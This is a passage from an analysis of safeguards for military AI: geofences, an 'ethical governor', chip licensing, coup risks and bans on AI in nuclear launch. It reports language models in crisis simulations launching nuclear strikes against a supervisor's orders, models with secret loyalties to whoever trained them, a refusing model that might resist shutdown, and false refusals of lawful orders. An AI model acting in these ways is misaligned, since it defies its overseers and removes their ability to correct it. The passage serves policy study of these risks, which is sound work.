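Patell and Guest are more hopeful about geofencing, which prevents a weapon from working outside a set area. Their example is a Minuteman III missile that disables itself if it crosses into an adversary's airspace, even though the target is within range. They contrast a geofence, which depends on the weapon's location, with a ban on first strikes, which requires a complex judgement about what is happening in the world.

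Two governments can write a geographic boundary into an agreement as a list of coordinates. Engineers can test the weapon on both sides of the boundary and prove that its program correctly compares its position with those coordinates. Position errors can also be expressed as distances, so if a drone's position may be wrong by 50 metres, a 50-metre margin covers the error.

The weapon would have to determine who started a war, which no instrument can measure. It would have to distinguish an attack from an accident or an exercise, work out who was responsible, and decide whether, say, a cyber attack on a power station counted. Governments argue about such questions for years, even with all the evidence. They could not easily agree on a specification, so engineers would have nothing exact to prove or test.

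A geofenced weapon that receives false information about its position may enforce the wrong boundary, and Patell and Guest accept that geofencing does not eliminate the problem of deception. A geofence also does not restrict which targets a weapon attacks inside it. If the twenty drones described earlier may attack only in one valley, the geofence does not protect a school in that valley.

A Minuteman missile that can't enter an adversary's airspace can't retaliate against that adversary, which is its main purpose. The paper doesn't discuss this drawback. Fences suit weapons that operate over friendly territory, such as interceptors that shoot down incoming missiles.

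American policy already includes part of this idea, since the Pentagon's directive requires an autonomous weapon to finish its attacks within the area its commander intended. The commander sets a new boundary for each mission. A permanent boundary that the owner can't secretly move and a rival can check is still speculative. Either kind would help against a sabotaged or misaligned model if the model couldn't alter the boundary, and against an intruder who couldn't issue a new one.

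### Arkin's ethical governor

The roboticist Ronald Arkin, working at Georgia Tech with US Army funding, designed an "ethical governor" that, unlike a geofence, checks what the weapon is about to hit. It sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon that would carry it out, and it can block the attack.

The governor checks each proposed attack against two lists of rules. One contains prohibitions, mostly from the laws of war. The other contains obligations from the mission's rules of engagement, such as an order to engage enemy convoys. The weapon may fire only if the attack breaks no prohibition and at least one obligation requires it. In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009) insist on the second condition because they think it isn't enough for a killing to be permissible. If an attack meets both conditions, the governor looks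 for the weapon and aiming point that would do the least harm to civilians.

Arkin's team tested the governor in simulation. One scenario was based on a 2006 news report that the US military had declined to bomb Taliban fighters gathered in a cemetery. The simulated drone recognised the fighters as enemies and proposed an attack, but the governor blocked it under a rule that protects cultural property.

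People could overrule the governor, but the design makes this harder in one direction than in the other.

| Governor's decision | Operator's action | Result | Who must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't fire | None | The weapon can't fire | Nobody |
| Don't fire | Override | The weapon can fire | Two people with separate codes, ideally the operator and an immediate superior |
| Fire | None | The weapon can fire | Nobody, beyond those who authorised the mission |
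| Fire | Override | The weapon can't fire | The operator alone |

The two-person override adapts and strengthens the Pentagon's safety precept about two separate messages by requiring two people. The system would show both people every rule they were about to break, then report the override to military lawyers and international authorities. But Arkin and colleagues advise against using this override and say it may be wise to leave it out, so that the system "can only err on the side of not firing". Leaving it out favours "never" over "always", which is easier to defend for a drone that hunts convoys than for one that protects troops from incoming fire.

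Arkin (2009), in *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment*, reported to the Army that a prototype of the governor was complete. The prototype ran in simulation, and its rules were meant to prove the concept rather than to cover a real battlefield. Patell and Guest cite a 2020 study that suggested such a governor could keep autonomous weapons within the laws of war but found several technical problems unsolved. They think the hardest is turning a legal rule into signals that a machine can detect.

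The cemetery rule, for example, applies when the system has identified a target and the target is close to a cultural landmark. The governor has to get both facts from other parts of the system. If a sabotaged recognition model reports a bus full of civilians as an enemy convoy, the governor's rules will require an attack and none will forbid it. The governor would be more effective against a misaligned planner that proposes unlawful attacks on targets the sensors have identified correctly. Arkin and colleagues also kept opaque machine learning out of the parts that apply the rules, so that people could inspect them, and did not let learning change those parts during a mission.

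An intruder would have to pass the login checks or obtain two sets of codes. But people far from the battlefield have some of the most important control over the machine, because they write the rules of engagement and translate them into a form it can use. Arkin and colleagues point out that badly worded rules have already contributed to the deaths of human soldiers.

### Locks in AI chips

Other researchers would put the lock in the hardware that runs AI. The version most like a PAL is offline licensing, in which a chip works only if it holds an unused licence from a regulator. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) described a minimal design that a manufacturer could deliver through a firmware update, a change to the chip's built-in software. It estimated that existing chips might support this within a year if they had some fairly common security features. It presented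 the design as only a partial solution and expected that determined attackers could defeat the lock on some chips, though perhaps not cheaply or on thousands at once.

A more ambitious proposal is to supervise what the chip does. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) develops researcher David Dalrymple's idea of putting the chip and a second processor in a tamper-proof enclosure. The second processor could confirm facts about the chip's work to outsiders without revealing the rest, and optionally enforce a set of rules. Possible uses include restricting roughly where chips operate and limiting how much computing goes into training a model. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls these devices "conceptual". Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the technology might take several more years.

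Both proposals are about large-scale AI development, most of which happens in data centres, rather than about weapons. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), for example, presents secure location reporting as a way to support export controls and keep chips from untrusted buyers. These mechanisms protect against a form of capture, since stolen licensed chips would stop working when their licences ran out, much as a stolen warhead is of little use without its code.

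Chip licensing stops resembling a permissive action link (PAL) once the chip has its licence. A PAL blocks a step that every nuclear explosion of that kind needs, but a licence permits a set amount of computing, which a sabotaged or misaligned model can use just as a sound one does. The supervising processor might one day enforce finer rules, but somebody would first have to express "don't attack civilians" as a rule about calculations, which is harder than the task the governor's designers faced.

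The regulator would hold the keys to a licensed chip. That is acceptable for a company's data centre, but few armed forces would want such a chip in a weapon, because a licence that failed to arrive would disable the weapon just as a missing launch code would. A foreign buyer would also see the chip as a kill switch, though an openly declared one. The flexible version might be easier to accept, because its designers want several states to be able to rely on it.

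### When the commander is the danger

All these restrictions leave someone in control of the weapons, and that person may be the threat. A geofence that kept a country's drones inside its borders would prevent them from invading a neighbour, but it would not stop a general from using them against the country's own parliament.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group could use AI to seize power. In the past, anyone who attempted a coup needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, some of whom might refuse. A leader with enough obedient machines would need far fewer accomplices. The paper also warns of secret loyalties, a form of subversion in which a model appears to serve the state but really serves whoever arranged its training.

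For military AI, Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy systems from several providers and that no single person direct enough of them to stage a coup. They also want audits for secret loyalties and explicit rules against AI assisting with coups, both in government contracts and in the documents that define how models should behave.

Buying from several providers should reduce the damage that one corrupt supplier can do. The Pentagon already does this to some extent, and in 2025 it made awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. But one person could still direct every supplier's model. Dividing command among several officers addresses that risk more directly. If a coup needed 300 drones and no officer controlled more than 100, at least three officers would have to conspire. Dividing command works less well against a head of state, who normally has lawful authority over all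 the officers.

Legislatures can provide a second layer of approval. Patell and Guest suggest giving Congress a larger role before the United States starts a war, but they show that the wording of such a law could easily fail to cover autonomous weapons. A 2014 bill on consulting Congress defined significant armed conflict as combat operations "involving members of the armed forces" that last, or that the President expects to last, more than a week. A first strike by autonomous weapons might involve no service members directly and end within hours.

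### Machines that refuse orders

Identity checks cannot stop a head of state who gives an unlawful order through the proper channels, so the remaining technical safeguard is a machine that refuses such orders. Arkin and colleagues asked whether a lethal autonomous system has a right, or even a responsibility, to refuse an unethical order. They answered with "an unequivocal yes", since soldiers too must obey only lawful orders. In the survey that Arkin's project completed in 2007, 59 per cent of respondents agreed that an autonomous robot should have such a right, though Americans were less willing than others to grant it. The typical respondent was a man in his twenties or thirties with a positive attitude to robots, so the results are a poor guide to public opinion.

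Refusing an order can mean very different things. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) points out that a machine can disobey its user while doing what its developer intended. Arkin's governor does this by applying rules that people wrote and can read. The same work illustrates the difficulties with HAL 9000, the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which turns on its crew to protect the mission as it understands it. A model that has learned to judge orders to attack may also start to judge orders to shut down.

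Patell and Guest consider training American AI systems to respect other countries' sovereignty so firmly that they would refuse to help destroy another state. Developers don't yet know how to make refusals reliable, and someone with access to a model's parameters can cheaply undo some of the training behind them. Even if the method worked, a permanent commitment that nobody could overrule would deliberately remove developers' ability to change the system's goals, which many researchers consider necessary for correcting its faults. The technique could just as easily make a bad principle permanent.

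False refusals are a more ordinary problem. Suppose one order in 100,000 is unlawful, and a model catches every unlawful order but also wrongly refuses one lawful order in 1,000. It would refuse about 100 lawful orders for each unlawful one. Commanders would soon want an override, and the person planning a coup would probably have access to it. The model would need to be far more accurate, or be required to refuse only in a few flagrant cases.

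Whoever defines those cases gains power over the armed forces. The Pentagon objected to Anthropic's two contractual restrictions partly for this reason, and it would object more strongly to a restriction that the software could enforce. A legislature would have more legitimacy than a company to write the rules, but its members can't inspect a model's parameters to see whether the developer followed them.

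### Leaving some systems unbuilt

In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged the warning false and did not pass it on as an attack. Fujimoto and Benz discuss his disobedience and suggest that if a system is too dangerous to be allowed to disobey, perhaps nobody should build it. Replacing Petrov with software would remove a safeguard if the software always followed procedure, and create a new hazard if it sometimes ignored procedure.

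They support their concern with experiments in which language models played national leaders in simulated crises. In a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues, all five models tended to escalate at first. Peaceful actions were more common overall, but most of the models occasionally chose violent or nuclear escalation. In 2025, Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in 12 newer models, including launching nuclear strikes in defiance of a supervisor's orders, and better reasoning did not reduce the risk. All these models are now old, and a simulation is weak evidence of what a model would do in a real command post. But the results are a reason not to trust a model with a launch decision just because of the instructions it has been given.

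For nuclear decisions, the alternative to better technical safeguards is to leave AI out. Senator Slotkin's bill would ban AI from the launch itself, and Shanahan would also ban its most dangerous uses around the launch. If a state kept to such a ban, it would address all three threats at the launch step, because there would be no model that could be sabotaged or misaligned, and the existing codes and procedures would still guard against intruders. A ban on the launch step alone would still leave the warnings exposed.

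A ban must also define clearly what it forbids. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) lists clear lines among the conditions that help arms control succeed, and cites agreements on chemical weapons, land mines and blinding lasers as successes, though with limits. "No AI in the launch decision" is a fairly clear line, but "no autonomous weapons" is not. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) note that the same loitering munition, a drone that circles before it crashes into a target, may need human authorisation on one mission and act on its own on the next, and that definitions based on "full autonomy" leave out most of the systems now in use. They propose extra oversight for any weapon that needs AI to work and whose AI contributes to a decision about lethal force, even if it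 only advises.

Rivals would find it hard to verify each other's compliance with a ban. Fujimoto and Benz add that private companies rather than governments lead the development of AI, and that the technology can change while diplomats are still negotiating. They doubt that it is time for formal AI arms control, and point to the confidence-building measures of the Cold War, in which states reduced risk by sharing information without agreeing to limits. A government can keep AI out of its own launch decisions without waiting for other states. It can inspect its own systems, and it benefits from the ban even if its rivals don't follow, because the ban keeps a faulty model from launching its missiles.
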